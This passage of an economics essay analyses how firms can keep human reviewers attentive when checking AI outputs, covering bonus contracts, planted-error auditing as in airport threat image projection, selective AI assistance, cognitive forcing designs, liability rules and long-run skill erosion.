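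They then consider any rule that bases pay only on which outputs are right, including rules with thresholds and comparisons between workers. For an agent who doesn't mind risk, they put the minimum at a constant times log(1/p), which grows much more slowly than 1/p. When errors fall from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, 1/p rises a hundredfold but log(1/p) only doubles.

A different payment rule can greatly reduce the firm's costs at realistic error rates. Suppose the firm pays the recruiter about $205 for every batch of 100 applications without an error. At p = 1.2%, she earns it 79% of the time if she checks every verdict and 30% of the time if she checks none. Checking every verdict therefore raises her expected pay by about $100, just enough to make up for $100 of effort, and she never does best by checking only some. Per application, the firm's expected payment to her falls from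 $103.92 to $1.61 and its total cost falls to $25.61, so it again prefers the better AI.

For a batch of fixed size, the required pay still grows without limit as errors become rarer. At one error in 10,000, the same kind of contract would cost about $125 per application. But the firm can use larger batches as the AI improves, and with 12,000 applications in a batch, the expected pay falls back to about $1.62. The logarithmic bound seems to hold only when the number of cases is fixed, although Yin and colleagues state it with a constant that depends only on effort.

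Long batches have practical drawbacks. A recruiter who reads 100 applications a day would wait about half a year for her bonus, and if she noticed an early mistake, she would have no bonus left to work for. The firm would also have to find out about every error, including rejections of good applicants.

AI can make care more expensive even if its error rate doesn't change. In Fahn, Li and Sun's *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (2026), AI reduces the effort that passable work takes by more than it reduces the effort that careful work takes. Settling for passable work therefore becomes more tempting. The following numbers fit their assumptions:

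- A successful result is worth $40 to the firm. Careful work always succeeds, and passable work succeeds 80% of the time.
- Careful work costs the worker $5 of effort and passable work $3. He could do as well as $4 elsewhere.
- The firm must pay $10 for a success to get careful work, because a 20% higher chance of being paid has to make up for $2 of extra effort. It keeps $30.
- AI cuts the two effort costs to $4.50 and $1. Careful work now requires a payment of $17.50, which would leave the firm $22.50.
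- The firm does better to accept passable work for an average of $5 and keep $27.

Although the tool makes every kind of work easier, the firm's profit falls from $30 to $27, and the worker's pay net of effort falls from $5 to $4. Fahn and colleagues add that workers who can adopt AI on their own may do so even though both sides end up worse off, so an employer can't always avoid the problem by not buying it.

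### Paying only for catches

The firm in the first illustration can write a better contract because it already records both the AI's verdict and the final one. It can offer a bounty that the recruiter earns only when she changes a wrong verdict to a right one. At p = 1.2%, the bounty must again be about $104, but she earns it on fewer than one application in a hundred, so her expected pay is $1. The theorems of Yin and colleagues don't rule this out, because they cover pay that depends only on whether the final output is right.

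The next table compares the contracts, assuming in each case that the recruiter checks every verdict.

| What the firm pays for | Expected pay, p = 1.2% | Total cost, p = 1.2% | Expected pay, p = 2.5% | Total cost, p = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct verdict | $103.92 | $127.92 | $49.75 | $99.75 |
| Each batch of 100 without an error | $1.61 | $25.61 | $1.15 | $51.15 |
| Each real error caught | $1.00 | $25.00 | $1.00 | $51.00 |
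| Each planted error caught | $1.00 | $25.00 | $1.00 | $51.00 |

Only the contract in the first row gives the firm a reason to prefer the worse AI. Under a bounty, the firm's total cost is $1 plus the cost of the errors that get through, so the total always falls as the AI improves. The firm has to investigate only the verdicts she changed. The bounty also never needs to exceed the harm it prevents. It would reach $10,000 only at an error rate of 0.0125%, where a check prevents just $1 of expected loss and is no longer worth making.

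Paying people to catch real errors causes problems when errors are rare. At p = 0.1%, the bounty is $1,250, and a careful recruiter earns it about once in 1,250 applications. If she goes three weeks without a catch, neither she nor the firm can tell whether she missed errors or there were none. She also has to estimate p herself, and if she thinks the AI is twice as reliable as it is, the bounty will look too small and she will stop checking. If she enters the AI's input data, she can also create errors and then collect the bounty for catching them.

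Rewarding people for catching errors, real or planted, has another flaw. On a yes-or-no question, someone can catch every error by reversing every verdict without reading the applications. In the illustration, this would earn her $1.25 per application without effort, whereas careful checking earns her $1 and costs her $1. The firm therefore has to deduct something for each correct verdict she reverses, and $1.30 would be enough. This problem doesn't arise in Yin and colleagues' model, because people in it never spoil a correct output. But Dell'Acqua's recruiters wrongly overruled the 85% AI on roughly 18 applications in every 100, so the deduction would matter in practice.

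### Planted errors

A firm that plants errors can choose how often there is something to catch. Yin and colleagues call their version sentinel auditing. With probability ρ, the firm replaces the AI's output with a known mistake, and the agent receives a bonus b if she corrects it. The rest of the time the AI works normally. She knows ρ and b when she chooses her effort, but not which cases are planted. Her best effort satisfies

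ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e),

where μ(b) is what the bonus is worth to her, q′(e) is how much a little more effort improves her chance of correcting an error, and c′(e) is what that effort costs her. The AI's error rate p doesn't appear, so her effort stays the same however good the AI becomes.

In the illustration, the firm could plant errors in 2% of applications and pay the recruiter $62.50 for each one she catches. If she checks everything, she catches a planted error about once every 62 applications, which again earns her $1 per application. To her, the AI appears to be wrong in about 3.2% of cases, so the firm gets the attention that a worse AI would produce while suffering only the errors of an AI that is wrong in 1.2%.

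Data-labelling companies have long mixed ordinary tasks with "gold" questions, whose answers they already know. These differ from planted errors because the AI may answer a gold question correctly, and a worker who copies it then passes the test. She gains from checking only when the AI gets the question wrong.

Planted errors take up some of the agent's attention with cases that produce nothing the firm can use. Yin and colleagues work out the best rate of planting for a firm that buys labels to estimate an average. Suppose the firm pays $1 per case plus $10 for each planted error caught, full effort costs the worker 50 cents, and making the planted errors costs almost nothing. Their formula then gives a rate of about 9%. Frequent small bonuses also work better than rare large ones for people who dislike risk, because they value a rare large bonus at less than its average payout.

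They tested the scheme on an opinion survey about the 2020 American election and on a set of protein data. It reached the same statistical precision as earlier methods of choosing which cases to send to human labellers, for about 80% less money on the survey and 70% less on the proteins. But the labellers in these tests were simulated and chose their effort according to the formula. The savings therefore assume that people respond to bonuses as the theory predicts, and a firm would most like to know whether they do.

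Planted errors would work as well outside the model only if the firm removed them before they took effect. A careful recruiter misses 20% of them, and if those took effect, they would cost the firm $40 per application, more than the $24 it loses to real errors. The firm must also be able to verify that a recruiter has caught an error, which is easy here because it planted the error itself.

Finally, the planted errors must look like real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output or reusing old mistakes that people have since corrected. They argue that nobody could recognise an old mistake as planted without checking it, because the AI really made it. But as the AI improves, it may stop making the old kinds of mistakes, and people could become good at spotting those while missing the new ones.

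The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) examined people who check matches proposed by face recognition software. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but reviewers were less able to catch the remaining ones. The 80% catch rate in the illustration might therefore fall as the AI improves. If it fell to 58% with the 1.2% AI, the firm's total cost with planted errors would rise from $25 to $51, the same as with the 2.5% AI.

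This alone would not make the worse AI preferable. If the better AI makes some of the same errors and no new ones, the recruiter would also have missed any error she misses now with the worse AI. The catch rate could fall to 58% for this reason, but no lower. The worse AI would be the better choice only if the improved one made new mistakes that were much more convincing than the ones it stopped making.

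### Planted bombs at airports

Airports have planted errors for at least two decades. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Software inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. When a security officer suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button and immediately learns whether the software put it there. If it did, she examines the bag again without the planted item. If not, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. When she misses a planted item, a message appears to tell her so (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*). The EU requires extra training for officers whose detection rate is below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise officers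 according to their scores.

The method addresses both reasons attention fails. It gives officers something to gain from looking carefully, and it makes the items they are looking for less rare. People tend to miss rare targets even when they are trying to find them, so making the items less rare could help even officers who would not respond to a bonus. The immediate feedback may also avoid the loss of trust that Bainbridge expected from a higher failure rate, because officers learn each time that the item was a test.

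Buser and colleagues analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 officers and about 1.2 million planted images. They also had the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who caught more planted images were more likely to catch the real items. Earlier evidence had been mixed. A 2017 study by Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between the two in one set of data and none in another.

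Each officer needs to see about 100 planted images before 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between officers rather than luck. This holds only if the images are hard enough that officers miss more than a tenth of them. Buser and colleagues consider 70% enough for a first indication, but for decisions that affect an individual they recommend at least 80% and ideally more than 90%. By the standard formula, which their data followed, reaching 80% takes about 170 images and reaching 90% takes about 390. A recruiter who saw one planted error in every 50 applications would have to read more than 19,000 before the firm could judge her by the 90% standard. Paying her for each catch doesn't require this precision, because good and bad luck even out over time, but the firm should be slow to dismiss her for a low score.

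Visible flaws in the images could help officers tell planted items from real ones. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 professional officers search 600 images from an airport's system, with and without the planted item. About one planted image in six had a visible flaw. Buser and colleagues report about one third for the earlier study in which officers rated the images. In some flawed images, a bomb lay at an odd angle while a laptop, a watch and a belt were lined up with the tray. In others, the item seemed to pass through a solid object. Flaws appeared in around 45% of planted images showing loose items in a tray, compared with around 7% of those showing bags.

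Officers were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to detect items at an odd angle, but no more likely to detect items that passed through others. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without the alignment flaws, officers at that airport would have missed 12.8% of planted items instead of 11.7%. This effect is small, and the contract in the illustration would still work if it were larger. If the recruiter recognised one planted error in six at a glance, she would collect those bonuses without any real checking, and the firm would have to raise the bonus by a fifth to keep her checking the rest. Her expected pay would rise from $1 to $1.25 per application. If she recognised half of them, it would rise to $2.25, and if she recognised them all, no bonus would make her check the AI's real output.

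None of this shows how much planted images increase attention. Riz à Porta and colleagues state that the method improves detection, but their experiment tested only how flaws affect it, and Buser and colleagues studied planted images as a measure of performance. A direct test would compare covert-test results at checkpoints with and without planted images. The officers in the airport's records also searched the images themselves, on machines without automatic explosives detection, so they weren't checking an AI's verdict that a bag was safe. A recruiter who sees a confident but wrong verdict may find it harder to keep looking.

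### A bonus for thinking independently

*When Thinking Pays Off* tested a different kind of payment on 180 people. Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and solving a problem without the AI takes effort worth 2 pence. A rational person will then follow an AI that is up to 33 percentage points less accurate than she is. If she would be right two-thirds of the time on her own, paying her an extra 3 pence for each problem she solves correctly without the AI removes this bias.

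Participants had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more if they had classified the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had classified the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low. In every group, these payments could total at most £1.80.

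| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve the image, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses changed what people did. With a bonus on every image, acceptance fell by three-quarters, but accuracy didn't improve, and people very often chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer. Some of them may have looked carefully and agreed with it, but others wrote that they did this just to collect the bonus. The bonus paid people for choosing to solve the image, which a firm can observe, and many made that choice without thinking independently. A bounty on catching the AI's errors would not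 have rewarded them for repeating its answer.

The bonus for images on which the AI was unsure looks more promising, especially where people usually beat the AI. But the evidence that it improved accuracy is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports the overall one-point gain as highly significant, with a t-value of 5. A gain of that size, about a tenth of a standard deviation, would normally give a t-value of about 0.5 with 60 people in each group. By the same calculation, even the gain of about 7 points on images where people usually beat the AI would not be significant, although the changes in acceptance and copying would be.

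Participants with the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load and finished fewer images. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 15 correct answers per person, compared with 16 without a bonus and 17 with the bonus on every image. A firm that wants the most correct decisions per hour might therefore prefer the scheme that encouraged copying.

### Who pays when the advice is wrong

A firm can also charge the recruiter a fixed sum for each error she lets through. She will check as long as 0.8p times that sum is at least $1, so at p = 1.2%, a charge of about $104 is enough. A careful recruiter would still pay it on 0.24% of applications, or 25 cents per application on average. The firm would have to raise her wage by $1.25 per application to cover the charge and her effort, but it would get the 25 cents back, so her attention would again cost it $1.

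This works only if she can pay. If the most she can lose over an error is $50, she will check the 2.5% AI but not the 1.2% one. Each application then costs the firm $51 with the worse AI and $120 with the better one, so the firm is again better off with the worse AI. Limited liability for employees therefore has the same effect as a limited budget for bonuses.

The rule must also apply when she followed the AI. Whenever she misses one of the AI's errors, she has accepted its advice, so a rule that excuses people for following the AI removes her reason to check. If she is still answerable for mistakes she makes when overruling the AI, she is safest copying it, as the decision-maker in Lagziel and Tsodikovich's model can be.

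The law more often has to divide liability between the AI's developer and the business that uses it. In *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) model a manufacturer that first decides how many situations its AI can handle alone, and a user who buys it and must step in for the rest. They look for the liability rule that works best when it has to influence both the manufacturer's investment and the user's attention. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh ask whether developers or operators should pay for harm caused by false information from AI systems. They find that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology develops.

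In the illustration, both the AI's error rate and the firm's contract with its staff affect whether that condition holds. Suppose the law makes the firm pay the full $10,000 for each error. If the firm can reward only correct verdicts, with the 2.5% AI it will spend $49.75 per application on checking to avoid $200 in damages. With the 1.2% AI, checking would cost $103.92 and avoid only $96, so the firm will pay the damages and nobody will check.

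If the firm can plant errors, it will pay for checking with either AI. With the better one, it would pay even if it bore only a little over 1% of the damages. If the developer bears all the damages, the developer has a stronger reason to reduce the AI's errors, but the firm has no reason to pay for catching those that remain.

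## Choosing case by case when the AI should help

Besides paying the recruiter to be more attentive, the firm can ask for her attention only where it is useful, since an AI's confidence usually varies from case to case. Suppose its confidence is 95% on 60 of every 100 applications and 60% on the other 40, and it is right that often. A recruiter who reads carefully is right 75% of the time on both kinds. If the AI decides the 60 and she decides the 40, they get 87 right. If the firm degrades the AI until she reads all 100 and relies only on her own judgment, she gets 75 right. The whole loss comes from the 60 high-confidence applications, where she gets 45 right and the AI would have got 57.

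Lowering the AI's accuracy on every application makes the recruiter work harder on the difficult ones, but it also removes good advice on the easy ones, where her effort adds nothing. Selective assistance is a rule that determines, case by case, whether the AI acts alone, advises the recruiter or stays silent, usually based on how confident the AI is. But the firm doesn't know in advance how she will respond to each prediction, and she may respond by working less.

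### Measuring what people do with a prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a way to choose the rule without first explaining how people think. Their method, which they updated in August 2026, applies to yes-or-no questions and has four steps:

1. Calibrate the AI, so that of all the cases to which it gives a 70% chance of "yes", 70% really are "yes". Record how often each prediction x occurs.
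2. Show people the prediction on every case and let them decide. The share they get right when they see x is V(x).
3. Compare V(x) with the AI's own accuracy, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Where the AI does better alone, let it decide.
4. Use the shape of V to choose whether people should see the exact prediction on the remaining cases, a vaguer one or none.

For example, suppose that predictions of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally common. If people see which one applies, their accuracy is the average of V(0.5) and V(0.9). If the AI gives both groups the same label, people know only that the chance is 0.7 on average, and their accuracy is V(0.7). When V is convex (bowl-shaped), the average of V(0.5) and V(0.9) is never below V(0.7), so showing the exact prediction is at least as good as the shared label. Where V is concave (dome-shaped), the shared label can be better.

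Economists call V a sufficient statistic because it captures everything the designer needs to know about people's behaviour. If people stop looking things up when the AI seems sure, they make more mistakes at those predictions, which lowers V there. Overconfidence and confusion about percentages lower V in the same way. The firm doesn't have to separate these causes or try every possible rule, because V predicts the accuracy of untested rules.

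This assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys, not on its wording or the mix of cases behind it. The assumption holds, for example, for a rational person who decides how hard to work after seeing the message and whose own information is otherwise independent of the AI's. It fails if she and the AI know exactly the same things. In that case, if the AI predicts 0.5, she is guessing too, but if a label of 0.5 covers a mixture of certain "yes" and certain "no" cases, she knows every answer.

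### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements in the database were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the predictions without internet access, while participants could search the web. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

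People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from the AI. When it gave a probability below 0.33 or above 0.69, people ignored it too often and would have been more accurate if they had copied it. They also put less effort into those statements, spending about 40% less time when the AI rated a statement as certainly true than when it gave a probability of 0.5.

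Participants gave the AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while teaching people to weigh the AI's predictions properly would have added only 0.1. Professionals may differ. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes an earlier paper, by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, in which radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information. That paper still reached a similar conclusion, that each case should go to a radiologist or to the AI, but rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

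In the second stage, the researchers used V to design several rules and predict their accuracy. They registered the rules in advance in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*. Then 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each rule.

| Rule | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% |
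| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best rule let the AI decide when its prediction was below 0.33 or above 0.69. People decided the rest, a little under half of the statements, with the AI's exact prediction shown to them. This rule beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, but showing the prediction added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing up the work, because people learn very little from a prediction close to 0.5.

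The largest error was in the bottom row, where people did better without the AI than V had predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think that statements the AI is confident about are also slightly easier for people, which violates their assumption a little.

### People worked harder without the AI and did worse

The experiment confirmed effort crowd-out. When people made every decision themselves, they were about 9% less likely to use outside sources and about 11% less likely to click the search link if they saw the predictions. They also spent 3.7 seconds less on each statement, which is a reduction of about 8% based on the paper's figures, although the paper puts all three reductions at 9% to 11%. These comparisons are mostly between the same people under different rules. When only the first rule each participant met is counted, none of the three measures falls significantly, but that comparison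 is too imprecise to rule out a fall.

People therefore put in more effort without the AI, but accuracy fell by more than 3 points. Hiding the predictions is the most extreme form of degradation, but the method also covers milder forms. Adding random errors to an AI and then recalibrating it gives people the same kind of vaguer message as blurring a good AI's predictions. If V is convex, no such blurring can raise accuracy. The estimated V was close to convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity (p = 0.96), although this doesn't prove that V is convex. Agarwal and colleagues also estimate that crowd-out made people's own judgement only 0.1 points less accurate overall, though 2.7 points less accurate on statements the AI rated very likely to be false.

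This is strong evidence against degradation in tasks of this kind, but Athey and colleagues' model predicts the greatest harm from a better AI when people do excellent work alone, and these participants didn't. Participants without the AI were right 68.9% of the time, and calling every statement true would have scored about 65%, so there was little good work for the AI to crowd out. Participants also saw each prediction before deciding how hard to work, so the experiment doesn't cover situations like driving, where a person must already be watching the road when the system fails.

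The 2026 update uses the same V to estimate what a better AI would change. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best rule would leave 13.9% of statements to people and improve on Sol alone by less than half a percentage point. If people had to make every decision, they would be right 83.0% of the time with Sol's predictions, compared with 74.1% with GPT-4o's on the same sample. So upgrading the AI would help even if people kept the final say, although they would lose part of the gain in accuracy. The update calculated these effects rather than testing them in an experiment, and it assumes that people in 2026 would respond to a prediction of 0.95 as people did in 2024.

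### When hiding or blurring a prediction can help

Dell'Acqua's model of the recruiter shows how withholding information might still reduce mistakes. Suppose again that reading an application takes her 0.1 units of effort and always reveals the truth. The AI gives half the applicants a 65% chance of being good and the other half a 95% chance. If she sees these figures, she reads the first half's applications and copies the AI on the second, so 2.5% of her decisions are wrong. If the AI describes all the applicants as "probably good", she knows only that each has an 80% chance of being good, which leaves enough doubt that she reads every application and makes no mistakes.

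The benefit disappears if her own reading is less reliable. If she read with the 72% accuracy of Dell'Acqua's real recruiters, she would copy the AI whether it gave the exact figures or the vague label, and 80% of her decisions would be right either way. Like degrading the AI, blurring its advice helps only if the person's own work more than makes up for the information she loses.

Whether the AI should help also depends on what determines the effort of checking. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a rational person who sees the AI's advice and then chooses how much more to find out. They prove that if there are only two possible truths, such as a candidate being suitable or unsuitable, no AI signal can make her decisions worse on average, whatever the stakes. Their result differs from the example above because, in their model, the effort of checking depends on how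 much uncertainty it removes. Once the AI has made her 95% sure, removing the rest of her doubt takes little effort. In Dell'Acqua's model, a full reading takes the same effort however sure she is. A recruiter who must read four pages to learn anything is closer to Dell'Acqua's model, while one who can stop as soon as she is satisfied is closer to that of Chen and colleagues.

When there are three possible truths, advice can do harm even under their assumptions. In their example, 10% of patients have a severe condition, 30% have a mild one, and 60% have something that treatment makes worse. Treatment is worth 3 to a severe patient and 1 to a mild one, and it harms each of the others by 3. Without AI, the doctor runs tests and makes decisions worth an average of 0.364 per patient. An AI then identifies every severe case perfectly. The doctor treats those patients and sends everyone else home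 untreated, because further tests no longer seem worth the effort. Her decisions are now worth 0.300, about 18% less, because the mild patients go without treatment. She is still better off, because she avoids the effort of testing.

Having the AI speak up only about severe cases would not solve this problem, because the doctor can infer from its silence that a patient isn't severe and will still stop testing. Any selective rule allows this kind of inference, which is why Agarwal and colleagues told participants what share of the statements left to them was true. The hospital could switch off the AI, but a better AI that could also tell mild patients from those whom treatment harms would make testing unnecessary. Chen and colleagues note that an AI that reveals the whole truth is best whenever one is available. When none is, they recommend monitoring whether people still order tests and review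 records, as well as whether their final decisions are right.

People may also misread a prediction, so withholding it can help even when doing so would not change their effort. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, analyse people who treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know. Suppose a recruiter starts with even odds on an applicant, sees an impressive degree and becomes 75% sure that he is good. The AI, using the same line of the CV, also gives 75%. If she counts this as fresh evidence, she becomes 90% sure, although she has learned nothing new. Amin and colleagues show that an informative AI can therefore make decisions worse when its information overlaps with the person's. The recruiter would benefit from knowing what the AI based its prediction on. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*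 (2026) models a related design, in which an algorithm points out selected features of a case, and concludes that the best features to highlight depend on how people interpret the selection.

The clearest experimental success for a vaguer AI message comes from lending. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 150 loan specialists decide which applicants would repay. Those who learned only whether the AI's score was above or below 50% decided correctly 4 percentage points more often, and about 7% faster, than those who saw the exact score. They were also correct 6 points more often than those who had no AI. A specialist who sees a score just above the threshold may trust her own doubts and reject the applicant. If she sees only "above 50%", she can't tell that applicant's score from those of much safer applicants, so she is more likely to approve him.

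The vaguer message worked here because people followed the AI more. The specialists knew nothing useful that the AI didn't, so their independent judgement could only make their decisions worse. The 4-point gain closed about 40% of the gap between the specialists and a person who used the information perfectly, and letting the AI decide would have closed the rest. These results support simplifying a prediction for people who resist good advice, but not making it vaguer to keep people attentive. In the fact-checking experiment, where people did know something extra, the three-level signal did no better or worse than the exact prediction.

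A designer can also show the AI's evidence but hold back its conclusion, hoping that people will think for themselves. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested this with 35 specialists in treating injured children. Their diagnoses were more accurate with the AI's summary and recommendation than without AI, but not significantly more accurate with the summary alone. They took about the same time in every condition. The small sample could have hidden a modest benefit, but nothing suggests that holding back the recommendation made them more careful.

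### Making people think before they accept

Another approach keeps the AI fully accurate and changes when or how people receive its advice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect such designs for people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks. The person can record her own decision before she sees the AI's, or choose whether and when to see its output. She may have to answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before approving something important, and the agent may have to stop for explicit approval before a step with serious consequences. Medicine and aviation have long used similar devices. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples.

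Mitchell and colleagues' position paper doesn't measure any effects. The best available figures come from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. These three slower designs had similar effects, so the table combines them.

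| | No AI | Advice at once | Decide first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The slower designs more than tripled the share of questions people got right when the AI was wrong, but they hardly changed overall accuracy because people also rejected more good advice. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people answered correctly about 72% of the time with immediate advice and about 67% of the time with the slower designs. Even with the slower designs, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

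The trade may still be worth making for a firm if accepting a bad verdict does much more harm than rejecting a good one. But a 30-second wait on each of 200 applications adds 100 minutes. Participants also found the slower designs more complex than immediate advice, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce trust. Nobody in the 2021 experiment had to give reasons for accepting a suggestion, so its results don't show whether Mitchell and colleagues' questions work, and a tired recruiter could answer them with the same stock phrase every time.

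Asking the recruiter for her judgement first also has an economic drawback. She chooses how much effort to make before she sees the AI's verdict, and in Athey and colleagues' model, this order lets a better AI do harm. She knows that a good AI will follow, so she has less reason to work hard on her own answer. The firm can prevent this by attaching consequences to her first answer, for example by basing part of her bonus on it. That part of her pay doesn't depend on the AI, so a better AI gives her no reason to work less for it. Participants in the 2021 experiment earned a flat $2.50, with a $3 prize for the top performer in each batch, so the experiment tested how answering first affected their habits more than their incentives.

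### Mistakes in predictable places

All these designs cost less if people know where the AI is likely to go wrong. In the earlier illustration of pay, checking a verdict costs the recruiter $1 of effort and catches 80% of errors. If the errors could be anywhere, she has to check every verdict. Suppose instead that they all fall in a known tenth of the applications, perhaps those with foreign qualifications. She can then check only that tenth and still catch 80% of the errors, and her average effort per application falls from $1 to 10 cents.

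The effect on her pay is much larger. Within that tenth, the AI is wrong 12% of the time, so a bonus of about $10 for each correct verdict is enough to keep her checking. She previously needed about $104. Averaged over all applications, the expected bonus falls from $103.92 to $1.02, and the firm's total cost falls from $127.92 to about $25. The firm no longer has a reason to prefer the AI that errs in 2.5% of cases, even though it still uses the crudest kind of bonus.

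Random degradation, by contrast, scatters new mistakes over cases where the AI used to be reliable, so the recruiter has more reason to check everything but less idea where to look. A firm that wants her to check a particular kind of application would do better to choose an AI that is reliably weak on that kind and reliably strong on others, or one whose confidence shows which kind it is handling.

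Few researchers have tested such a division of labour. According to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, only three of the more than 100 experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis split the task according to what people and machines do best. Researchers can measure how well people and AI each use particular clues. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) did this for a task in which one clue was a flickering face. The AI's predictions captured about 65% of the useful information, people's own decisions about 15%, and their decisions with the AI's help about 30%. Making better use of the flicker could improve people's decisions more than the AI's predictions, which suggests that training or a prompt to look for it might help them.

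The newest systems' strengths and weaknesses may be hard to predict. Mitchell and colleagues point out that generative AI has abilities that nobody programmed or anticipated, and that these work unreliably and fail in new ways. An upgrade can also change where mistakes occur. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* cites research from 2019 showing that updates which improve an AI's predictions may hurt the team's performance by making people rely on it too much. In the illustration, if an upgrade halved the error rate to 0.6% but spread the errors evenly across applications, a recruiter who kept checking the same tenth of applications would catch only 8% of the errors. Missed errors would then cost the firm about $55 per application, up from $24 before the upgrade. She could avoid this if the supplier told her what had changed, or if the firm tested the new version on past applications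 before she used it.

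## Effects on skill over time

The recruiter's effort can affect her later decisions as well as the current one, because she learned to judge applications by reading them. If an AI does most of the reading, she may be a worse judge in two years, even if its help improves every decision she makes today. This gives the firm another possible reason to limit the AI.

### How less effort becomes less skill

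*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* models this with three quantities, a person's skill s, her effort e and the level of AI assistance a. Together they make up the input to her work,

x = e + h(s, a),

where h(s, a) is the part that skill and the AI supply without any effort. In the simplest case it is s + a. Output p(x) rises with input, but extra input adds less and less. Each unit of effort costs her γ.

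She adds effort until the extra output is no longer worth the extra work. If x* is the total input at that point, skill and the AI supply h(s, a) of it, and her effort supplies the remaining x* − h(s, a). A better AI replaces her effort without changing output until h(s, a) reaches x*. After that, she makes no effort, and output rises as the AI improves. So as long as her skill stays the same and the AI always works, a better AI never lowers output.

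But skill doesn't stay the same. In the model, people move up a skill level at a rate λ(e), which rises with effort, and slip back at a constant rate μ. Suppose that recruiters are either novices (s = 0) or experts (s = 3). Output equals input up to 1, and each further unit of input adds 0.5. Effort costs 0.75 per unit, so x* = 1 and experts need no effort. A novice working at full effort takes a year on average to become an expert, and one who makes no effort takes ten. An expert slips back after two years on average. These invented numbers give the following long-run results:

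| AI assistance (a) | Novices' effort | Share of experts | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 67% | 1.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 61% | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 52% | 1.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 39% | 1.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 17% | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 17% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 17% | 1.75 |

Output is lowest at a = 1, where novices stop making an effort. Beyond that point their effort can't fall any further, so improving the AI only raises output. The firm does better with no AI than with one whose a is between about 0.45 and 1.8.

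A short trial would mislead the firm. When the firm introduces the AI with a = 1, two-thirds of its recruiters are still experts, and output jumps from 1.67 to 2.00. Output falls back to 1.67 after about a year and keeps falling towards 1.25.

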